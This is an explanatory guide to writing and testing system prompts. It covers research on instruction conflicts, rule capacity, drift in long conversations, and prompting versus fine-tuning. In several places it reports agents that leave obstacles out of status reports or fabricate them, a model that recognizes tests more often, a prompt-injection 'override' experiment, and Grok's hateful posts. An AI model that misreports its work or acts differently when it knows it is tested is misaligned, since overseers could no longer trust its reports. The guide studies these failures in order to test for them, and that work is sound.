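OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, and says that they substantially reduce the omissions. Anthropic reported similar success against fabricated status reports with Claude Fable 5. Both results come from the companies that sell the models, but they are plausible because the instruction asks for something concrete. The model has already run into the missing file and only has to mention it in its report. An instruction can't make the model report a problem it never noticed.

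The Codex instructions belong to that product, so a developer who builds a separate agent on GPT-6.2 should write and test their own. These could require every report to include a section listing what the agent couldn't open, run or verify, and what it did instead. To test this, the developer can remove a needed file from some tasks and count how many reports mention that it's missing. The test should also include tasks with nothing missing, because an agent required to list problems may invent some.

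Good results on such a test may not carry over fully to real work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognizes a test, the measured rate of omissions will be too low. Checking a sample of real reports against the agent's logs avoids this problem.

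### One-sided values

Flattery and omissions are faults whoever the user is. One-sided values are a problem because training can lead a model to give everyone the majority's answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three small base models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the training examples from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

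On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. If 70 percent of the examples came from one group, the model's answers matched that group's views more than 70 percent of the time. This happened with every model and training method, though the effect was weakest when the final stage was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

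Liu and colleagues then tried to change the learned answers without retraining. Their interventions included prompt injection, which inserts text meant to override a model's usual behavior. For Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention they call "override" changed 58 percent of answers when two stages of training had left the model neutral. It changed 10 percent when only the second stage had made the model lean Republican, and 2 percent when both stages had. At least in this small model, values that both stages had reinforced were very hard to change without retraining.

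### Describing a person or group in the prompt

Developers often try to serve a particular group by naming it in the prompt. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, comparing models' opinion poll answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers somewhat closer to the group's, but a substantial gap remained.

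Naming a group in a prompt can also produce stereotyped answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups in *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*. When a prompt assigned the model an identity, its answers often resembled what outsiders imagine members of that group would say more than what members actually said. The answers also varied less than those of real members. A developer who writes "the user is a blind retiree" may therefore get a response written for a stereotype of blind retirees.

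Adding more personal details to the prompt doesn't seem to solve the problem. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected records of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and had models predict each person's next response. In one version, the prompt began with an interview that gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results.

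The extra information made almost no difference. Its effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations across models and was equally small for base models and instruction-tuned ones. By comparison, instruction tuning made predictions worse by 0.11 standard deviations on average. But the experiment tested whether a model can imitate someone, and a chatbot can please a person without being able to predict which key they will press. The result is still a reason to doubt that a model can learn much about an individual from a demographic profile.

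A person's past choices are more informative. In *SynthesizeMe*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had a model read a user's earlier preferences, propose explanations for them and write a short description of the user. Adding the description to an LLM judge's prompt made it 4.4 percent more accurate at predicting that user's choices in Chatbot Arena. This modest gain did not require asking users for their age or nationality.

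The simplest approach is to describe the response the developer wants instead of the person who will read it. "Use plain text, describe every image and don't assume the reader can see the screen" is more specific than "the user is blind" and leaves the model less room to guess what blind people are like. The developer doesn't have to guess either if the user has stated these preferences.

### Janus and training on varied system prompts

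Another approach is to train a model to follow many different descriptions of what people want. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They collected about 65,000 requests and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system prompts for each, describing different preferences for style, the reader's background knowledge, the amount of information and harmlessness. One prompt might ask for an explanation for a beginner who likes analogies, and another for a terse technical answer to the same question. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a response to fit each prompt.

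Janus is a version of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, trained on these examples. On 921 test requests with new system prompts, Janus won or tied 75.2 percent of comparisons with Mistral's own chatbot, 72.4 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4 percent with GPT-4.

Those figures count every tie as a success. Janus lost 33.6 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4, so it won more often than it lost only if fewer than about 33 percent were ties. Matching a much larger model would still be a good result for a small one. The main finding is that training can teach a model to follow unfamiliar preferences, without a separate model for every user. However, GPT-4 Turbo generated the preferences, and real users may have some that it wouldn't generate.

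*System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models* (2025) removed the dependence on GPT-4 Turbo by using open models to write system prompts for existing training examples that had none. It then adjusted the responses to match the prompts. Models trained on this data did better on the Janus benchmark and lost little on other tests.

### Grok in July 2025

A model that follows its system prompt closely will also follow a bad one. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People first suspected a line in Grok's published system prompt, added days earlier, that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line the same day.

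xAI gave a different explanation on July 12. It said that a change to the software around the model had brought back outdated instructions for about 16 hours, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. One instruction told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its answer, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

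According to xAI, its engineers ran experiments with different instructions removed and found the ones that had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo the posts it was answering, including hateful ones. The company removed the outdated code and published the new system prompt.

xAI did not publish the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much the model's training contributed. Many chatbots would probably have refused to praise Hitler under the same instructions. But the explanation is plausible, and the instruction to reflect a post's tone closely resembles the line about matching the user's "vibe" that OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT's prompt ten weeks earlier. Such a line seems harmless when the developer tests it on friendly messages. In a hostile thread, it is an instruction to be hostile. Anyone who writes one should test it on the worst messages the product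 is likely to receive.

### When the preferred answer isn't the accurate one

Users who get flattery often don't want it removed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on personal conflicts. Some of the 1,604 participants discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better and were more willing to use the model again.

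People can only choose flattery over accuracy if they can tell which one they are getting. The participants who trusted the sycophantic model more had not decided to accept worse advice. This is an objection to the argument that flattery is the users' choice, and that a company that overrides the stated preferences of adults is claiming to know their interests better than they do.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, the assistant may adapt its tone to the user, but the factual content of its answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrased it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personalisation within Bounds* that governments and companies set limits within which users can adjust the model to their own preferences.

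With a billing assistant, for example, the customer can choose a friendly or blunt tone, but the account record determines whether a refund is coming. The customer would prefer to hear that it is, so a prompt that maximized satisfaction at the end of the chat would encourage the model to promise a refund even when the record shows none.

Moral and political questions are harder because someone has to decide what counts as accurate. Huang and colleagues' test used the majority verdict of a Reddit forum as the correct answer about who had behaved badly, but a different community might have judged some cases differently. On such questions, a developer has no good reason to make every user accept the majority's view or the developer's own. The prompt can tell the model to say which parts of its answer are facts and which are judgments, and to answer from a particular tradition or political position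 if the user asks.

The same rule works for someone who asks only for encouragement, perhaps the night before presenting a business plan. The model can praise what is good in the plan and leave out minor criticisms that the person has no time to act on. If the plan depends on a sales figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, the model should still point out the error.

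## Conflicting instructions, long conversations and new models

A prompt can pass every test and still stop working later. Someone may have added a rule that contradicts an older one, or users may be holding longer conversations than the developer tested. The prompt may also be unchanged but running on a newer model. These failures are easy to miss because the responses usually still read well.

### Which instruction should win

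Suppose the billing assistant's system prompt sets a limit of 100 words and a customer writes, "Explain every charge in detail." No response can satisfy both. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an order of priority for such conflicts, called the instruction hierarchy. System messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank text returned by tools, such as a file or a web page. If a customer uploads a letter that ends "reply by Friday", the assistant should treat that line as information about the letter.

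Wallace and colleagues used invented examples of conflicting instructions to train models to follow the higher-ranking one. OpenAI later trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. But only the chat template's markers indicate who wrote each message, so following the ranking is a learned behavior that can fail.

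In early tests, models were weak at prioritizing conflicting instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarizes two benchmarks from 2025. In IHEval, performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little. In Control Illusion, models responded more to claims of social authority than to the intended order of priority.

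Newer commercial models do much better when a rule is firm and the user asks for something it forbids. Researchers at a security company built *IH-Benchmark*, which includes 499 conflicts between the system prompt and the user. On average, 32 model configurations followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of these conflicts. GPT-5.4 followed it in 98.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1 percent, and a large Qwen 3 model in only 60.4 percent. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the average was 96.6 percent, so the conflict caused most of the failures.

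Compliance varied with the kind of rule, averaging 93.8 percent for rules about permitted topics and opinions, 68.7 percent for rules that required certain details from a record, and 53.2 percent for a ban on using any tools. A developer whose assistant must always give the due date should therefore test whether it still does so when a customer asks for a one-line answer.

In *IH-Benchmark*, the strictest wording of a rule did worse than a moderately strict one, which may be because of the scoring. The strictest version also required the model to refuse in specific words, and a response that followed the rule but refused in other words counted as a failure.

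### When both instructions look reasonable

The ranking is much less reliable when neither instruction looks like a firm rule. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models tasks with instructions that no response could satisfy at once. For example, the system message might ask for one style of capitalization in field names and the user for another. A system prompt normally differs from a user message in position, role and label, so the researchers kept the text of each instruction fixed and varied only these three features. A program scored nearly 1.9 million responses.

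| Model family | System instruction won against a later message | First of two lines in one message won | First of two lines in separate messages won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% | 72–90% | 25–48% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% | 80–95% | 23–63% |
| gpt-oss | 63–76% | 75–76% | 53% |

Each range covers models of different sizes, and the Qwen range also includes runs with reasoning on and off. The percentages leave out responses that followed neither instruction. When those responses are counted, the larger gpt-oss model followed the developer's instruction 51 percent of the time and the smaller one 35 percent.

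In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was at the start of the system message than when the same text was at the start of a user message. This happened with every model, and the difference ranged from 6 to 49 points. The tool definitions, which were also in the system message, may be part of the cause, since the drop didn't appear in formatting tasks without tools.

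These results look far worse than those of *IH-Benchmark*, probably because the two studies tested different things. A ban on discussing competitors is plainly a rule, but a capitalization style may be only a default, so a model that switches to the user's preferred style may be doing what the developer would want. Many of the models Laddha and colleagues tested were also small. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which also used conflicts over format and wording, found that some of its eight models favored the system message, some favored the user, and some favored neither.

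Developers can avoid many of these conflicts by saying which rules users may change. For example, "Answer in under 100 words unless the customer asks for more detail" tells the model what to do when a customer wants a longer answer. Developers then have to rely on the hierarchy only for the few rules that must always apply.

Developers have to read prompts to find conflicting instructions, because responses rarely mention them. Using a keyword count, Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.92 percent of the responses that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. Anthropic found conflicts by reading transcripts of its own use of Claude Code. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user's message and instruction files clashed. Claude could usually work out what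 the user wanted, but it had to think harder first. Developers can check for such conflicts by printing everything the model received for a few real requests and looking for contradictory instructions.

An LLM judge may miss these failures. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judges tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On one set of examples with frequent conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. It is safer to have a program check whether the response followed the system prompt's rules, and to have a person check any rule that a program can't.

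### How many rules a prompt can hold

Long prompts are more likely to contain conflicts. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could clash, and 40 rules form 780. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested up to ten instructions at once and found that tension between them was an important reason compliance fell as the number grew.

*Prompt Design at Scale* asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word count and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and the table shows how often an essay obeyed all of them.

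| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The decline looks steeper than it is because an essay fails if it breaks even one rule. Suppose a model follows each rule independently with the same probability. If Claude Sonnet 5 had been as reliable per rule with 40 rules as it was with 10, it would have written a perfect essay $0.938^4$, or about 77 percent, of the time. It did so only 24 percent of the time, so it was also following individual rules less reliably. On the same assumption, its reliability per rule fell from 99.4 to 96.5 percent, a change few people would notice by reading a handful of responses.

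Much longer lists produce obvious failures. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can write a business report that includes up to 500 given words. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored IFScale's data for 24 model configurations, which followed 92 to 100 percent of the instructions when there were ten, but only 7 to 69 percent when there were 500. Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Instruction Capacity*, a survey of such tests, that the errors on long lists were mostly omissions. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, were almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start.

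The number of instructions a model can reliably follow varies from prompt to prompt. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop in compliance above 15 constraints in nearly all the models it tested, whereas Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini could apply 37 or 38 simple word-replacement rules with 95 percent accuracy. The difficulty of each rule matters as well as the number of rules. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed a rule about characters per line 99 percent of the time when it was the only instruction, but 20 percent of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5's compliance fell from 97 to 2 percent.

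Those two models are old, but the comparison is useful for diagnosing why a model keeps breaking a rule. The developer tests the rule alone and then in the full prompt. If the model follows the rule only when it is alone, the prompt is too crowded or another instruction conflicts with the rule. If the model breaks the rule even when it is alone, the wording may be at fault or the model may be unable to follow it. If possible, a program should count how often the model complies. In one test that Kutomanov cites, an LLM judge scored compliance with ten instructions at 0.657, while a program scored it at 0.213.

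A developer can shorten a crowded prompt by including instructions only when they apply. Anthropic moved Claude Code's instructions for reviewing and verifying code into separate files, which the model opens when it needs them. A billing assistant's software could add the rules on sales tax only when the account has a tax charge. Software can also enforce some rules itself, for example by adding a required closing line after the model finishes.

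### Long conversations

Models can also stop following a rule as a conversation continues. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds. They suggested that the system prompt has less influence as more text accumulates after it.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with rules taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns." They tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and an LLM judge checked each response. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26 percent when the user gave one rule at the start, by 38 percent when the user gave three at the start, and by 63 percent when the user started with one and added two more along the way.

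Part of that last drop comes from the extra rules, since the models had one rule to follow on the first turn and three on the last. But adding rules gradually also seems harder in itself. When a new rule arrived every five turns, the models had all three from turn 11 onward, yet they did worse than models given all three at the start. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall, and its accuracy fell by up to 12 percent with one rule, 25 percent with three, and 40 percent when the rules arrived gradually.

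Stronger models show little decline in shorter conversations. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at five points between turns 3 and 12. The average success rate was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, averaging 62.4 percent and falling ten points. The test had only 125 responses per model, and the main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested. Responses that followed the rule but handled the request badly also counted as failures.

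Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause of these failures. Zhu and Yuan copied each conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate its rule. It could do so in 88.6 percent of failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for more than half of the failures, but the figure was still 84.4 percent without that model. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports the same pattern when users kept pressing models to refine research ideas. To detect drift, developers therefore have to check the model's responses in test conversations at least as long as real ones, rather than ask it what its rules are.

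The usual remedy is to repeat the rules near the end of the conversation. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images while requirements accumulated over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The evidence on newer models is less encouraging. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, having models periodically restate their brief reduced violations for some but not others. Canaverde and colleagues found that replacing a rule with a new one restored accuracy to its first-turn level, but it then often fell faster than before.

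A developer should repeat only the rules that the model stops following in tests, because repetition can also make a model apply a rule too often. The reminder should be a new message rather than an edit to an old one. OpenAI says that from GPT-6.2 on, its interface discards the model's saved reasoning if the software changes earlier parts of the conversation, and answers can get worse. Users who have added requests one by one can restate them all in a single message, or start a new conversation with that message.

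### Shorter prompts for newer models

An old prompt can work less well on a new model, even one that follows instructions better, because many of the prompt's instructions correct faults that only the old model had. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Some rules had prevented rare disasters, such as deleted files, but were wrong in ordinary cases. Anthropic found it could delete many of these and let the newer models use their judgment.

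Anthropic gives no scores or details of the evaluations. It moved some of the text it cut, putting the review instructions into separate files and the advice on using tools into the descriptions of those tools. It dropped examples of tool use because they limited what the newer models tried, and clearer names for a tool's settings could replace them. The result therefore supports reorganizing a long prompt as well as shortening it.

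OpenAI reports that in a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised GPT-5.6's scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent, while cutting the number of tokens by 41 to 66 percent and the cost by 33 to 67 percent. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and tells developers to test the change on their own tasks. It doesn't say how long the original prompts were or which cuts helped most, so a developer whose prompt is already short shouldn't expect the same improvement.

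Anthropic warns that instruction files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. If they include an instruction to explain internal reasoning in the response, Claude Fable 5 may refuse, and an older model may then answer instead.

### Older techniques on newer models

Two outside studies tested whether prompting techniques lose their value as models improve. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* compared three pairs of older and newer models from 2023 and 2024. Each model wrote 195 Python functions, three times per technique. The table shows how many more or fewer functions worked with each technique than with a plain request.

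| Model | Two examples | "Think step by step" instruction | Right and wrong examples of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +10.2% | −1.2% | +8.2% |
| GPT-4o | +2.8% | −2.0% | +9.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | −5.5% | −3.2% | −5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.4% | −1.3% | +6.4% |
| Mistral 7B | +11.0% | +10.0% | +6.6% |
| Mistral Large | +11.8% | −3.8% | +12.2% |

The study concludes that gains shrank for GPT models and continued for Qwen, but its figures are more mixed. For GPT, only the gain from ordinary examples shrank, while the gain from showing right and wrong reasoning together grew slightly. For Qwen, both kinds of example made the older model worse and the newer one better. The Mistral pair compares a small model with a much larger one, so size may explain the difference. The numbers are also small, and GPT-4o's gain of 2.8 percent amounts to only two or three functions.

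Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a strict prompt for school mathematics problems that told the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and no outside common sense. On 100 problems, GPT-4o was right 97 percent of the time with this prompt and 93 percent with a simple request to think step by step. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 was right 94.00 percent of the time with the strict prompt and 96.36 percent with the simple one. Khan calls this reversal a prompting inversion.

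In one problem, a $40 shirt is 25 percent off, with a further 10 percent off the sale price. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 applied the first discount and stopped at $30, because the problem didn't give the second discount as an amount of money. With the simple prompt, it gave the correct answer, $27.

The evidence for an inversion is weak. Khan ran each problem once, and the difference on GPT-4o came from only four problems. The identifier he gives for GPT-5 is dated about ten months before that model's release, so it isn't clear which model he tested. GPT-5 also scored 94.00 percent with no added instructions, so the strict prompt did no worse than the bare question. A simple request still helped, which makes the paper's title too strong. Ariel and colleagues found that gains in such studies also depend on the baseline, because a model may already reason when given a plain request.

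Almost all of this evidence comes from coding and mathematics, where a test or an answer key shows whether a shorter prompt made the answers worse. A coding test won't detect that a support assistant has become curt or has stopped telling customers when a refund decision is due. A developer can reasonably expect a newer model to need fewer instructions on how to do a task but just as many facts about the company.

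### Moving a prompt to a new model

The following procedure expands on OpenAI's advice to start from a prompt that works and remove one group of instructions at a time.

1. Save the old prompt, its settings, its scores and the exact identifier of the old model. A general name isn't enough, because a company can point it at a different model. "gpt-5.6", for example, is an alias for a model called gpt-5.6-sol.

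2. Run the held-out requests on the new model with the prompt unchanged. Alter only what the new model's interface requires. GPT-6.2, for instance, no longer accepts the temperature setting, which controls randomness. Compare the responses with the old model's, and score exact rules and correctness separately. If the results are good enough, the developer can stop here.

3. Fix contradictions, delete repeated instructions and check the maker's guide for known problems. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 offers sample instructions for particular faults, but recommends each one only to developers who have seen that fault in their own product.

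4. Remove one group of instructions at a time, such as the examples, the warnings in capital letters or the advice on method. Use the tuning requests for this, and save the held-out set for the final comparison. Before removing a rule for a rare but serious case, add requests that test it. Otherwise the scores can't show any harm.

5. If a cut causes a fault, restore only the instruction that prevents it. A shorter version may be enough. Anthropic says that one brief instruction can steer most of Claude Fable 5's behavior as well as a list of every unwanted habit.

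6. Compare the final prompt with the original on the held-out requests, with both running on the new model. Small losses can otherwise add up unnoticed. With 200 requests, the margin of error is about 6 points, so eight cuts that each cost 2 points could all look harmless and together cost about 16. Run some long conversations and some requests that conflict with the system prompt as well.

7. Record each version with its date, the model, the scores and the reason for every change. Keep the LLM judge and its instructions fixed throughout, or a change in the judge could look like a change in the responses. The reasons will help with the next migration, because a rule that someone added to correct one model's habit is a good candidate for removal when that model is gone.

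## Choosing between a better prompt and further training

A developer may revise a prompt many times and still find that the model breaks a rule or writes in the wrong style. The alternative is to train the model further on sample responses or preference pairs. Training costs more at the start, and nobody can read its result as they can read a prompt, so it matters how much of the improvement a prompt can achieve alone. Researchers have compared the two approaches since 2021, mostly by testing a carefully prompted base model against a model with further training.

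### A long prompt and how to train it in

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried to turn Anthropic's early base models into an assistant with a prompt alone. The 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without tuning it on any test. The prompt raised accuracy on about 200 questions in which a model had to pick the better of two responses, mostly for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, and larger models benefited more. The prompted models also often avoided harmful behavior, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

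The smaller models wrote worse Python code with the prompt, probably because it confused them. The two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, wrote better code with it.

The long prompt took up well over half of the 8,192 tokens these models could read at once, and the computer had to store and process it for every conversation. Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt wouldn't have the same effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. If the list is in the prompt, the model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list instead teaches the model that such lists are common, which doesn't make it likely to begin a new text with 64.

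They therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to make the predictions that the original model makes with it. The training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\right),$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text from a large collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is zero when the new model, with no prompt, predicts every text exactly as the old model did after reading the prompt.

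Contractors chose the prompted model over the distilled one about 53 percent of the time, which is weak evidence that the distilled model was slightly worse. They didn't compare either model with an unprompted one, because an unprompted model would rarely have kept to the format of a conversation. Their choices don't show how much the prompt helped.

With context distillation, a developer can finalize the wording of a prompt while it is still easy to edit, then train the model to behave as if it had that prompt, without collecting preference pairs. But this training can only reproduce what the prompt already achieves.

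### InstructGPT against a prompted GPT-3

A few months later, Ouyang and colleagues compared prompting directly with preference training. They had labelers compare the largest InstructGPT model with a GPT-3 model of the same size. The labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time when GPT-3 had no special prompt, and 71 percent when it had the few-shot prompt that won a competition among the researchers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points of reward, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap.

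The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-3, because the requests came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, who were used to giving plain instructions. But GPT-3's prompt was a serious attempt, since it had won a competition.

Further training was no better than prompting when the training data didn't resemble customers' requests. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks with instructions, and did the same with a similar collection called T0. Labelers rated both models about the same as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. Many tasks in those collections have short answers that a program can check, whereas more than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

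In tests of toxic language, InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked both models for respectful text. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. Training had made the instruction more effective, so the improvement depended on both the training and the prompt.

### How much a few examples can replace

By 2023, base models were much better, and some researchers doubted that they needed so much training to become assistants. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured what the training changes. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each point, given the request and the answer so far. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were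 part of stylistic or cautious words, such as "However" and "cannot".

Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a base model already has the knowledge and that training mainly teaches it an assistant's manner. But the measure understates the effect of training, because the base model is given the chatbot's answer so far before it predicts each token. If that answer begins "I cannot", for example, the base model will probably continue the refusal. And in an answer of 250 tokens, the remaining 7.8 percent is about 20 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token.

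URIAL is a prompt designed to give a model the manner of a trained assistant without further training. It contains a general description of a good assistant and three sample answers, 1,011 tokens in all. Each answer addresses the question, gives details, often in a numbered list, and ends with a summary. One responds to a request for help with hurting a friend by explaining what is wrong with doing so and suggesting something better.

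An LLM judge scored responses from one to five on six qualities, including safety. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with the URIAL prompt. The preference-trained version averaged 4.47, so URIAL closed about nine-tenths of the gap. A prompt with plainly written examples closed less than a fifth of it. With URIAL, two stronger base models scored higher than their makers' own trained versions, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. Lin and colleagues still expect training to be necessary for some work, such as coding, mathematics and agents.

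*Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the handwritten prompt with an automatic search called DRPO. GPT-4 Turbo picks the criteria that matter for each request, such as admitting ignorance when a question is about recent news. It then scores the response on those criteria, explains the faults and proposes a revision. The search keeps several promising versions at each step. It first improves a set of 16 sample answers, then a system prompt for the particular model. Each new request gets the two most similar samples.

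The table shows average scores on five qualities, leaving out safety. "Trained" means the version of each model that its maker had fine-tuned.

| Model | Base, basic prompt | Base, DRPO | Trained, basic prompt | Trained, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

The abstract's claim that base models with DRPO outperform their trained counterparts holds for the first two models but not for Llama 3, the newest. It also depends on giving the trained models only a basic prompt. When both versions got a DRPO prompt, the trained one won twice and tied once. URIAL also lost its earlier lead in this study, which used a newer and stricter version of GPT-4 as the judge. URIAL scored 3.56 on Mistral 7B and 3.97 on Llama 2 70B, slightly below the trained versions with a basic prompt.

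Another version of GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, so the search may have picked up some of the judge's biases. On base models, most of the improvement came from the sample answers. Mistral 7B scored 4.04 with the samples and a basic system prompt, and searching for a better system prompt added only 0.02. The system prompt mattered more for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions. Its score was 4.14 at the start, 4.34 with the new system prompt alone, 4.42 with the samples alone and 4.55 with both.

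### Where examples fall short

The strongest reply to URIAL came from Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They tested it on MT-Bench, which asks a follow-up question after the first response. Across nine pairs of models, the trained version always had the higher average. These are five of the pairs:

| Model | First response, URIAL | First response, trained | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, trained |
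|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first responses, URIAL beat the trained versions of only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the two models on which Lin and colleagues had reported wins. It trailed the trained versions of the Llama 3 models and GPT-4 by a much wider gap. Either the makers of these newer models had trained them better, or the original result depended on trained versions that were easy to beat.

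Part of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first responses, and 7.00 with URIAL. The trained version did well under almost any settings.

Scores stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples, and adding three examples chosen by search worked better than adding many at random. With those three, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on first responses, against 8.27 for its trained version. The examples also had to pair each question with a correct answer. When the researchers moved each answer to the next question, the score fell from 7.81 to 2.13.

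Zhao and colleagues then gave both methods the same data, from 3 examples to 4,000. With high-quality examples, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on first responses. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted models did worse than a base model without examples. The researchers think the model copies the style of the examples, which were single exchanges, too closely. Adding two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the fine-tuned version.

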